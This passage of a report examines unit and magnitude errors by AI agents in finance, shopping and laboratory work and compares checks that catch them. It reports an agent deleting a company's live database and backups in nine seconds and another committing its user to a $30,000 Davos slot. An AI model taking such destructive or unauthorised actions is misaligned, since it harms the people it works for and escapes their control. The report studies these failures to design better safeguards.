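A shared setting can repeat one mistake across everything that depends on it. The token in Moonwell's February error, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The oracle should have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ether. The new configuration left out that step, so the oracle reported a price of $1.12. The pump example also omitted a conversion, but here the missing factor was nearly 2,000. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that roughly 181 borrowers lost about $2.68 million.

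The same thing could happen in a laboratory that uses plastic plates with 96 wells. If an agent enters the wrong volume for one well, the odd result may stand out from the other 95. If it enters the wrong volume for the whole plate, all the samples are wrong by the same factor, including the controls, which are samples with a known result that researchers include to expose mistakes. Comparing the wells with one another won't reveal the error, but the controls may if their expected values are known in advance.

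### What limits the harm

Physical limits cap the size of some errors. If an agent tells a robot to dispense 5,000 mL instead of 50 mL from a bottle that holds 500 mL, at most 500 mL can come out, so the amount dispensed is at most 10 times too large instead of 100. The bottle's capacity does not limit errors that make the robot dispense too little.

Financial losses can level off in a similar way. Suppose someone borrows $1,200 against one cbETH worth $2,200. If the oracle reports $220, a buyer can pay off about $220 of the loan and take the token, which leaves $980 of bad debt. If the oracle reports $1.12, the bad debt is almost $1,199. The second pricing error is nearly 200 times as large as the first but adds only 22% to the bad debt, because the bad debt can't exceed the loan. When the reported price is far too high, as in November 2025, an attacker can borrow no more than the platform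 has available to lend.

#### Measurement and time

Feedback from a measurement limits harm only if a person or program can act on it in time. Suppose an agent must set a pump, which takes its rate in microlitres per minute, to deliver 2 mL an hour from a 50 mL syringe. The syringe should last 25 hours, and a technician checks it every hour. If the agent converts neither unit, the pump runs 17 times too slowly. At the first check, the technician finds that it has delivered 0.12 mL instead of 2 mL and can correct the setting. If the agent converts millilitres to microlitres but not hours to minutes, the pump runs 60 times too fast and empties the syringe in 25 minutes, before the first check.

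According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, there were "four minutes of chaos" before Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrowing limit, and other users had already seized 1,096 cbETH by then. Protos reports that liquidations continued after the limits took effect, and MEXC dates them to 14–18 February, so the sources disagree about how much of the damage happened in those first minutes. In the November case, an attacker began exploiting the false price within 30 seconds.

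Moonwell's managers couldn't correct the price right away, because any change to the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Delays like this give people time to find a mistake before it takes effect, but in this case the procedure didn't stop the error. The faulty configuration had passed a vote with 99.1% approval, according to the software developer liguang he in *$1.78M Gone in 4 Minutes*.

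A delay is most useful on actions that are hard to undo. In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Ta Nea's *Αδιανόητο* (2026) reports that the agent's command went through an old part of the hosting company's system that had no delayed-deletion protection. The hosting company later restored everything from emergency copies that its customers couldn't normally use. An agent can send a wrong quantity just as quickly, though this was not a quantity error.

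#### Whether someone can undo it

Many purchases are reversible. Target, an American retailer, adopted terms in March 2026 under which customers have authorised whatever its AI shopping agent buys, but they can still return the goods, according to Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by agent errors, CBS News reports in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*

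These protections have gaps. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* describes a woman whose agent normally sent her a link to approve each credit card purchase. The agent bought a bikini with store credit, which didn't trigger the link, and she couldn't cancel the order. Laboratory and medical actions are often harder to reverse than a purchase, since nobody can take a reagent back out of a mixed sample or return a drug that a patient has received.

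### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how often errors would escape. If agents carry out $N$ actions a day that involve quantities, a share $p$ are wrong, and checks catch a share $c$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{uncaught errors per day} = N \times p \times (1 - c)$$

Take a hypothetical group of laboratories with 10,000 such actions a day, of which 0.1% are wrong, and checks that catch 90% of the errors:

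$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 1$$

None of these numbers comes from a measurement. The formula is more useful for seeing what happens when one of them changes:

| Change | Uncaught errors per day |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Half as many actions | 0.5 |
| Half the error rate | 0.5 |
| Checks catch 95% | 0.5 |
| Checks catch 99% | 0.1 |
| Checks catch 80% | 2 |
| 30% of actions are wrong | 300 |

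Small changes in the share of errors caught make the largest difference. Raising it from 90% to 99% removes nine out of ten of the remaining errors. The error rate is the most uncertain term. The rate in the last row is close to Mistral Small 4's on conversion questions. A stronger model that writes out its steps might have an error rate far below 0.1%.

The formula also counts every error equally. If 999 errors cost $1 each and the thousandth costs $1 million, the average cost is about $1,001, which is far from the cost of any of them. Estimating harm requires looking separately at the few actions that could do serious damage.

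#### When errors come together

The estimate fails in a different way when errors are correlated. Suppose all 10,000 actions depend on one setting, which the agent chooses afresh each morning and gets wrong 0.1% of the time. The checks either catch a wrong setting or miss it completely. The average stays the same, but the pattern changes:

| | Independent errors | One shared setting |
|---|---|---|
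| Average uncaught errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one on a given day | 63% | 0.01% |
| Number on such a day | Usually 1 or 2 | 10,000 |

With a shared setting, the laboratories would average about 27 years between bad days. They could go a decade without one and reasonably conclude that their system was safe. Among a thousand such groups, each with its own setting, a bad day would occur in one of them about every ten days.

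Correlated checks are worse, because they also raise the average number of errors that get through. Three checks that each catch 90% of errors would let through one error every 100 days if they failed independently. If all three miss the same errors, they are no better than one check, and an error gets through every day. In a personal post, liguang he says that an AI code reviewer and human reviewers approved the faulty Moonwell change before the vote. Whether or not that account is accurate, a wrong price did reach users after several people had the chance to stop it.

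### What deployed agents have done so far

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 include several wrong quantities, but few that are clearly unit or magnitude errors. Nyheter24's *Icas stora miss* describes one of the clearest, at a supermarket in Västerås, Sweden, that used an AI chatbot to take orders from Facebook comments. A customer remarked that each box contained 18 ice creams. The bot treated this as an order for 18 boxes and reserved 324 ice creams. The manager confirmed the mistake, the shop contacted the customer, and staff began checking orders by hand.

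The most expensive case is Moonwell's in February 2026, but AI's role in it is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 was listed as co-author of the code change that contained the error, but the published accounts don't establish whether the model or the human contributor wrote the faulty line. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as an AI incident but states that a human developer could have made the same mistake. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and faulted the project's testing. People had also approved the program that contained the error, so no agent was acting on its own when the loss occurred.

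In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, pashpashpash describes a third case, involving an agent called Lobstar Wilde that had its own cryptocurrency wallet and often gave small sums to strangers. It bought about $300 worth of a token for a man who had asked for money, then sent him tokens worth roughly $450,000, about 1,500 times as much. The developer traced the error to a crash, although it looks like a misplaced decimal point. The wallet already held a large stock of the token, a gift from its creator, but the only record of this was in a session that could no longer load. After the purchase, the agent checked the balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all. Checking the balance before the purchase as well would have shown how many it had actually bought.

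According to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold the tokens for only about $40,000, far less than the headline figure, probably because there weren't enough buyers.

Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that in November 2026 an agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in Matt Smith's grocery basket. The agent first suggested that it had misread a line in a photograph of his shopping list. When Smith replied that eggs weren't on the list, the agent had no explanation, and the cause is unknown. The intended quantity was apparently zero, so the error factor is undefined. By the agent's account, Smith checked out the basket himself, so he could have noticed the 72 eggs before paying.

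| Case | What went wrong | Unit or magnitude error? | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish supermarket | Items per box became a number of boxes | Yes | None; the shop contacted the customer |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | A price in ether became a price in dollars | Yes, but AI's part is uncertain | $1.78 million of bad debt |
| Lobstar Wilde | The whole balance went out instead of one purchase | Magnitude error with no unit or decimal mistake | Tokens nominally worth $450,000 |
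| Grocery agent | 72 eggs that weren't on the list | Cause unknown | 72 unwanted eggs |

Other mishaps involve an amount but aren't errors of this kind, because nobody confused its unit or scale. CBS News reports, for example, that an agent secured its user a speaking slot at Davos for $30,000, which he couldn't afford.

### Why no serious case has been confirmed

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deployed agent causing serious harm by getting a unit or power of ten wrong. Such errors may be rare or unreported, or agents may not yet do enough of the work where these errors would be dangerous.

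The lack of known cases is, by itself, little evidence about the error rate. If an event has not occurred in $n$ independent actions, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about $3/n$. After a million actions, the limit would be about one in 333,000. But nobody publishes how many actions involving quantities agents take, and the rule assumes that every serious error comes to light. If only one in ten did, the limit would be ten times higher.

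These errors are probably under-reported. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports of harm from AI systems, so someone must first notice an error and connect it to an AI system. An experiment that fails because an agent added a tenth of the right amount looks much like any other failed experiment. The incidents with the eggs and the tokens became news because the people responsible for the agents wrote about them online.

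Medical note-taking is a parallel case. About 5,000 doctors in Ontario use AI scribes, programs that listen to consultations and write notes. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* describes an official audit that found the province had approved scribes that produced incorrect, invented or incomplete notes. Officials said they had received no reports of patient harm. This may be because doctors, who have to review the notes, corrected the errors, or because nobody traced a later harm to a faulty note.

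The errors reported from AI scribes are some evidence that unit mistakes are uncommon. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* lists confused drug names, missing prescription instructions and a diagnosis that reversed the result of a scan, none of which is a unit error. However, patients may find a wrong diagnosis easier to spot than a wrong decimal place, and scribes mostly write down quantities without converting them.

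Limited deployment has the most direct evidence, at least for shopping. Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026) cites a survey by the US National Retail Federation in which only 6% of people who used AI bought things through it, and 45% said nothing would persuade them to. It also reports that 22 models failed nearly 43% of shopping tests run by Visa. In 54% of the failures, or about 23% of all the tests, they recommended a product that didn't meet the customer's needs. The best models failed almost a fifth of the tests.

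Those failures weren't necessarily quantity errors, but they make it unlikely that agents owe their clean record to rarely making mistakes. The weaker models' results on the conversion tests support the same conclusion. Serious harm may be rare for now, since most of the known cases involve shopping or cryptocurrency, where the worst result is lost money, and many orders can be cancelled or returned. We can't infer from this record how often an agent would cause harm if it set infusion pumps or prepared doses.

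## Which checks catch these errors, and what does each miss?

The share of wrong quantities that checks catch varies with the type of error. A check that compares units may stop every mass entered as a volume but let every misplaced decimal point through. Other checks look at the size of the number or recalculate it, so they miss different errors.

### Dimensional analysis

Dimensional analysis tests whether an equation could be true by comparing the dimensions of its two sides. Software can do this by storing each dimension as a list of its powers of mass, length and time. Volume is (0, 3, 0), and flow rate, which is volume per time, is (0, 3, −1). To multiply two quantities, the software adds their lists, and to divide one by the other, it subtracts the divisor's list.

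Suppose an agent has to work out how long a pump must run to deliver a volume $V$ at a flow rate $Q$, and it multiplies where it should divide:

$$t = V \times Q$$

The time on the left is (0, 0, 1), but the right side is (0, 3, 0) + (0, 3, −1) = (0, 6, −1). The lists differ, so the equation is wrong whatever the numbers are. The correct formula, $t = V/Q$, gives (0, 3, 0) − (0, 3, −1) = (0, 0, 1).

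The check takes almost no time, and GNU's conversion program applies it to every request. If two units have different dimensions, the program prints a "conformability error" and returns a failure code that other software can detect. However, it still converts between units whose dimensions are reciprocals. A user who enters 20 miles per hour and asks for seconds per mile gets 180, with a note that the program has inverted the value. A script that reads only the number would miss the note, although a strict setting turns off reciprocal conversions.

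False alarms are rare and mostly come from unit labels. For example, the same program treats "pound" as a unit of mass, so it does not convert pound-seconds to newton-seconds unless the user writes "lbf", for pound-force.

The exponents show why a dimension check would have missed the orbiter's error. Force is (1, 1, −2), and multiplying it by time gives

$$(1, 1, -2) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, -1)$$

for pound-seconds and newton-seconds alike. Only a check that compares the units themselves can tell them apart. Plain numbers have no dimension either, so $t = 60V/Q$ would pass, even if the 60 came from an unnecessary conversion of hours to minutes.

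### Units as types in a program

Many programming languages give each value a type, such as number or text, and reject operations that combine types wrongly. Some extend this to units. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a small formal language that treats lengths in metres and lengths in feet as different types. Adding them is an error until the programmer explicitly converts one, and the language allows conversion only between units of the same dimension. It would therefore reject adding pound-seconds to newton-seconds, which a dimension check would allow.

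The conversion factor still has to be right. In F#, a widely available language with unit types, the programmer writes the factor by hand. The language checks that 3.28084 has the label "feet per metre", but not that it is the correct number. Allen's language takes its factors from declarations and tests them for contradictions. For example, a programmer might declare that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and, by mistake, a yard is 0.9 metres. Then

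$$\frac{3 \times 0.3048}{0.9} = 1.016$$

The result should be exactly 1 but isn't, so the language rejects the declarations. It can catch the error only because the declarations overlap. If the programmer had declared only the foot and typed 0.3084 instead of 0.3048, the language would have had no other declaration to check the number against.

Unit errors are common enough in ordinary software to justify checking for them. Allen cites a 2017 study that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. He also cites a weather model in which an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, which made the result a trillion times too small.

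In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), language models wrote programs for a spacecraft trajectory competition. They repeatedly mixed up kilometres with metres and days with seconds, and when a calculation failed, they rarely printed the intermediate values to find out why. Unit types could prevent these mix-ups if the agent labelled each value with the correct unit.

#### Why types don't protect a file

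Allen proves that once a program has passed the unit check, a computer can remove the units from its values and still get the same numbers. As a result, unit types need not slow a program down, but the program may write a number to a file without its unit.

If SM_FORCES had used unit types and labelled every impulse in pound-seconds, and the navigation software had labelled every impulse in newton-seconds, both programs would have passed their checks. SM_FORCES would still have written 10 pound-seconds to the file as the number 10, without a unit. The navigation program would then have read it as 10 newton-seconds, because its programmers would have used the unit the specification required.

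Allen leaves unit checks between separately written modules for future work. The language also can't yet handle temperature scales, because their different zero points don't fit a system built on multiplication. It has no way to repeat a calculation until it converges, so programmers can't yet use it for most real work, though other languages could adopt its theory. Programmers would also have to label the units throughout a program, which takes time.

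### Sending the unit with the number

A tool call has the same weakness as the file. The needle tool described earlier accepted any number as a distance. This version of its schema also requires a unit:

```json
{
  "name": "lower_needle",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "distance": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "value": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
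          "unit": {
            "type": "string",
            "enum": ["um", "mm", "cm", "in", "not_stated"]
          }
        },
        "required": ["value", "unit"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["distance"]
  }
}
```

The agent copies the quantity as the user wrote it. A deterministic tool, meaning ordinary software that always gives the same output for the same input, then converts it to the centimetres that the robot needs. If the user asked for 5 mm, the possible calls have these results:

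| Value and unit in the call | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, mm | Sends 0.5 cm to the robot | Correct |
| 5, no unit | Rejects the call | The agent has to try again |
| 5, mL | Rejects the call | The agent has to try again |
| 5, not_stated | Stops and asks the user | A delay, but no wrong movement |
| 0.5, mm | Sends 0.05 cm | Ten times too small |
| 5, cm | Sends 5 cm | Ten times too large |

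The call with 0.5 mm could come from an agent that converts the distance to centimetres itself but keeps the original label, so the software converts it again. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) reports a similar mistake in a system that reads curves from published graphs. One graph showed the square of a quantity, so either the model or the software had to take the square root. When it wasn't clear which of them should do this, the system could take the root twice or not at all, and either error put the result off by about eight powers of ten.

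The developers then told the model to report the plotted values and say what they represented, and left the conversion to the software. The error on that graph fell to about 10%. They also added a second check that the values were plausible for the stated quantity, and it flagged three papers. For two of them, the final values were within a factor of 1.6 of a human curator's. The third paper's values were still wrong by a factor of about 2,500 because of a mistake in reading the graph.

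The conversion should not go back to a language model. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) describes a layer between agent and tool in which a model converts units and checks ranges. The model is sensibly instructed to report a failure instead of silently retrying, but it could still get the conversion wrong. Tool results need units too. *RITE* (2026) tests shopping agents on tool errors that trigger no warning, including results that fit the schema but contain a wrong value.

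The main drawback of a stricter schema is the work of writing it and the converter, though strict type rules can also cause false alarms. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tool documentation, at first marked 15 calls wrong because they followed the schema and gave values such as 2019 as numbers, while the answer key had them as text.

#### A wrong quantity in valid form

Schema checks cannot show whether an agent understood the request. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) describes a model that calculated an average temperature of 35.6 °F, treated it as 35.6 °C, converted it to Fahrenheit in a valid call and answered 96.08. The converter worked correctly, since 35.6 °C is 96.08 °F, but the model had given it the wrong unit.

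In an example from *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026), a user asked a small Qwen model to order "a five pound bag of rice", and the model entered 5 in a field that counted items. Requiring a unit would not have caught the error, because "5 bags" would have been valid. An automatic checker did mark the call wrong, but it had the expected answer, which a real shop would not have. People also make this kind of error with software that calculates correctly, as the dosing errors that remained with PEDIDOSIS showed.

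Requiring the agent to quote the exact words a quantity came from would catch some of these errors. Software could compare the quoted "5 mm" with 5 cm in the call and stop the movement. This check wouldn't help if the request itself were wrong or didn't give a unit.

### Range limits

A range limit rejects any value below a minimum or above a maximum. Suppose the correct settings for a pump are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the highest allowed setting is $R$ times the lowest. If an error makes a setting $k$ times too large or too small, the limits catch it in a share of cases equal to

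$$\frac{\log k}{\log R}$$

as long as $k$ is no greater than $R$. Larger errors always fall outside the range.

| Size of the error | Caught if the range spans a factor of 1,000 | Caught if it spans a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (pounds and kilograms) | 11% | 34% |
| 10 (one decimal place) | 33% | 100% |
| 17 (the unconverted pump setting) | 41% | 100% |
| 60 (minutes and hours) | 59% | 100% |
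| 1,000 (milli and micro) | 100% | 100% |

Limits based on what a machine can do are usually wide, so they miss many errors. A range set for one task can be much narrower, but it will reject some unusual requests that are correct. If agents carry out 10,000 actions a day and 2% of the correct ones fall outside the range, staff will have to review about 200 false alarms a day. At an error rate of 0.1%, those 10,000 actions would include only 10 real errors.

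The software must also convert the value to a known unit before it applies the limits. Otherwise a limit of 800 mm could allow a movement of 800 cm.

### Recalculating and reading back

A second calculation is useful if it doesn't reuse the figure in doubt. In Montreal, multiplying by 1.77 again could not reveal that the factor was wrong. Similarly, an agent's tests can contain the same error as the program they test. Weighing the liquid is a more independent check. With the unconverted pump setting, a balance would show 0.12 g of water after an hour instead of 2 g.

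An independent measurement, such as weighing the liquid a pump delivers, catches mistakes in reading, converting and delivering the quantity, as long as whoever takes it works from the original request. It can't catch a mistake in the request itself. It also takes time, and it comes too late if the first few millilitres can do harm. False alarms should be rare, because a unit error is usually much larger than the normal difference between two measurements. A tolerance of 10% would catch every wrong setting in the pump example. Somebody still has to respond when the results disagree, and nobody responded adequately when Mars Climate Orbiter's Doppler-only navigation solutions kept placing it closer to Mars than other solutions did.

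A quicker check is to read the value back. Before the pump starts, software reads the setting the pump received and displays it in the user's unit. A user who asked for 2 mL per hour and sees "0.12 mL per hour" can stop the run.

The software has to use its own conversion factor to convert the setting back. If it uses the agent's, the two conversions cancel out and the result is 2 mL per hour again, even if the factor is wrong. Allen's calculus includes a proof that the declared sizes of the units can't affect the answer when a distance is converted from metres to feet and back. Reading back also fails if the agent changed the original request in its own notes, because the user or the software may then compare the setting with the wrong figure. Reading back produces no false alarms if the display is accurate, but somebody has to read the display.

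### Asking and approving

Asking which unit was meant is the only direct remedy for a missing unit, and it works only if the agent or the software detects that the unit is missing. A schema that requires a unit may make the problem worse, because models often make up missing values. The "not_stated" option in the needle schema lets the agent record that the unit is missing, but the agent may still choose "mm" because it seems the obvious unit.

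Failures of this kind may make up a small share of failed tool calls. *SPRING-5* examined 121 requests that neither of its two models could handle with the tools' original documentation. In eight, the expected call contained a value that the user had never given, and in two more, the documentation didn't explain what form a value should take. The most common problem, in 50 cases, was that the documentation called for a special value that the schema did not allow, which asking the user wouldn't have fixed. The study covered tools in general, so it doesn't measure how often people leave out units.

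Every question makes the task wait for an answer, which may take seconds during the day and hours at night. A user who gets too many unnecessary questions may also start answering without thinking.

Human approval has the same weakness, but it can catch errors that no automatic check covers. A technician who regularly uses the robot may see that moving the needle 50 mm would push it through the bottom of a vial. Someone without that experience may approve the move, and even an expert is unlikely to spot an error of 10% or 20%. The error is obvious if the approval request reads "You asked for 5 mm. The needle will move 50 mm", but "Approve distance = 5?" gives the technician almost nothing to judge.

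If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving 10,000 actions a day would take 83 hours of staff time. Approval is therefore practical only for the few actions that could do serious damage.

### Evidence from working systems

Three recent studies tested systems that could help catch wrong quantities. None was designed to measure how many unit errors its system would catch, although one found a unit error by chance.

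#### A checker for liquid-handling robots

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Opentrons OT-2, a relatively cheap pipetting robot that can't sense whether it has drawn up or released liquid. Before a run, a language model checks the robot's program against 22 written rules, such as using a fresh pipette tip between a sample and a control. During the run, a camera monitors the tip.

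The researchers tested the rules on 24 programs. Eleven were supposed to be correct, and each of the other 13 contained one deliberate error. Two of the "correct" programs, which came from the manufacturer's tutorials, turned out to reuse tips in a way that broke the rules. That left 15 faulty programs and nine sound ones:

| Method | Faulty programs missed, out of 15 | False alarms, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
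| Rules and a language model | 0 | 1 to 3, depending on the model |
| Language model without the rules | 0 | 3 to 8, depending on the model |
| Rules in ordinary software | 5 | 2 (calculated from the reported score) |

The best combined versions had an F1 score of 0.97 but still wrongly flagged one in nine sound programs. The test included so few programs that the true rate could be much higher or lower. The check took about 6 seconds with GPT-4o and 57 seconds with a free model from Nvidia, a short delay before an experiment that may last hours.

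The rules cover contamination, the order of steps, missing steps, and using the right source and destination. None of the errors the paper describes is a wrong unit or a misplaced decimal point. A laboratory could add a rule about volumes by editing the rules file, but the perfect detection rate doesn't show how well that would work, because each deliberate error broke a rule already on the list.

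The camera checks whether the robot carries out its instructions. In recorded tests with the larger pipette, it caught 23 of 36 failures, such as releasing only part of the liquid, and raised false alarms on six of ten normal transfers. It detected large shortfalls more reliably than small ones, catching all three cases in which the tip released only 25% of its liquid but only one of three in which it released 75%.

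In live tests with coloured dye, the standard version caught partial releases in six of ten runs. Having a vision model examine every transfer caught all ten, but raised the estimated cost per 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33. Clear liquid in a clear tip is hard to see, so in five runs with water the standard version caught none and examining every transfer caught one. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after a failure, which could be too late to protect the next well if the robot reused the tip.

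Checking that the pipette tip is empty after dispensing shows whether the robot released all the liquid, but not whether the requested volume was correct. If an agent asks for 500 µL instead of 50 µL and the robot releases all of it, the tip will be empty and the check will pass.

#### Tools that contain a researcher's method

*It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) presents software that repeats one researcher's analysis exactly. The language model chooses the tool and its settings but doesn't write the analysis code. The tool rejects any call that doesn't fit its schema.

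They compared it with three commercial AI systems on one set of measurements of light from a semiconductor. The task was to find the exponent $b$ in

$$I = aP^b$$

where $I$ is the brightness of the emitted light and $P$ is the power of the light shining on the material. Each system received the same request four times:

| System | Exponent over four runs | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's tool | 1.025 each time | 34 seconds |
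| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.001 to 1.025 | 5 minutes 15 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.899 to 1.000 | 4 minutes 21 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 0.24, from invalid fits | 1 minute 50 seconds |

In all four runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because it left out a unit conversion on one axis of the data. The researcher's tool avoided this error because its developers had built in the necessary steps. But this was one conversion in one dataset, and the tool was made for this analysis, while the commercial systems had only a short request in ordinary language.

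A fixed tool will also repeat its own mistakes. When the developers interviewed the researcher, 7 of her 30 answers contradicted the tool's first version. For example, the developers had used the wrong type of curve and too strict a standard for fit quality. That version could have returned the same wrong results for months. Adamidis and colleagues also fitted the data with a different curve and range, and got an exponent of 1.036. This differed from the tool's result by 0.011, which was within the uncertainty, so the recalculation supported that result.

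The model can still give such a tool a wrong value. Another of their tools measures patterns in electron microscope images. The model reads the magnification from the image and passes it to the tool as a label such as "x40000". If the model misread this as "x4000" and the tool recognised that setting, every measured distance would be ten times too large.

Most of the work comes before the tool is in use. The interviews took at most three half-hour sessions, and the first version took about an hour to write. But the researcher then had to test the tool on real data and report each mistake. Afterwards, she could check a result in minutes because she knew what it should look like.

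#### Signals inside the model

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tried to detect wrong tool calls from a model's internal activity. They recorded this activity at the end of each call and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell correct calls from wrong ones. They ran 18 open models on 750 requests each but excluded the least accurate models from the probe tests.

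For most of the remaining models, the probe scored a wrong call higher than a correct one more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked better on large models. Probes trained on some types of error also detected others, so they might detect unit errors without being trained on any.

The false alarms are a serious problem. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of the correct calls from models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% from models with about 8 billion. For the larger models, 1,000 calls would give roughly these results:

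| Share of calls that are wrong | Wrong calls flagged | Correct calls flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 306 | 23% |
| 1% | 9 | 337 | 3% |

A probe could therefore flag calls for closer review, but blocking every flagged call would stop far too many correct ones. The probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of closed models don't have.

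Yeats and colleagues put about 3% to 9% of all calls in a category for plausible but wrong values. Most unit errors would belong there, but the paper has no separate count of them. The bag of rice example comes from a version of the same benchmark, so the category may include a few quantity errors. A probe may also work less well if the model has misread the request and nothing in its internal activity marks the answer as doubtful.

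### Which check for which error

The table compares the checks by how they work, because no study has measured them all on the same set of unit errors. "Yes" means the check should catch the error if it works as described above. "Partly" means the result depends on the size of the error, the source of the second figure or what the reviewer knows. "Units carried" means each value's unit stays attached to it and ordinary software does the conversion.

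| Error | Dimensional analysis | Units carried | Range limit | Independent recalculation | Reading back | Asking | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass given where a volume belongs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Pound-seconds read as newton-seconds | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Conversion left out or done twice by the model | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
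| Wrong conversion factor | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Misplaced decimal point | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| No unit in the request | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Request misread but call valid | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Correct setting but wrong amount delivered | No | No | No | Yes, if it measures the amount | No | No | No |
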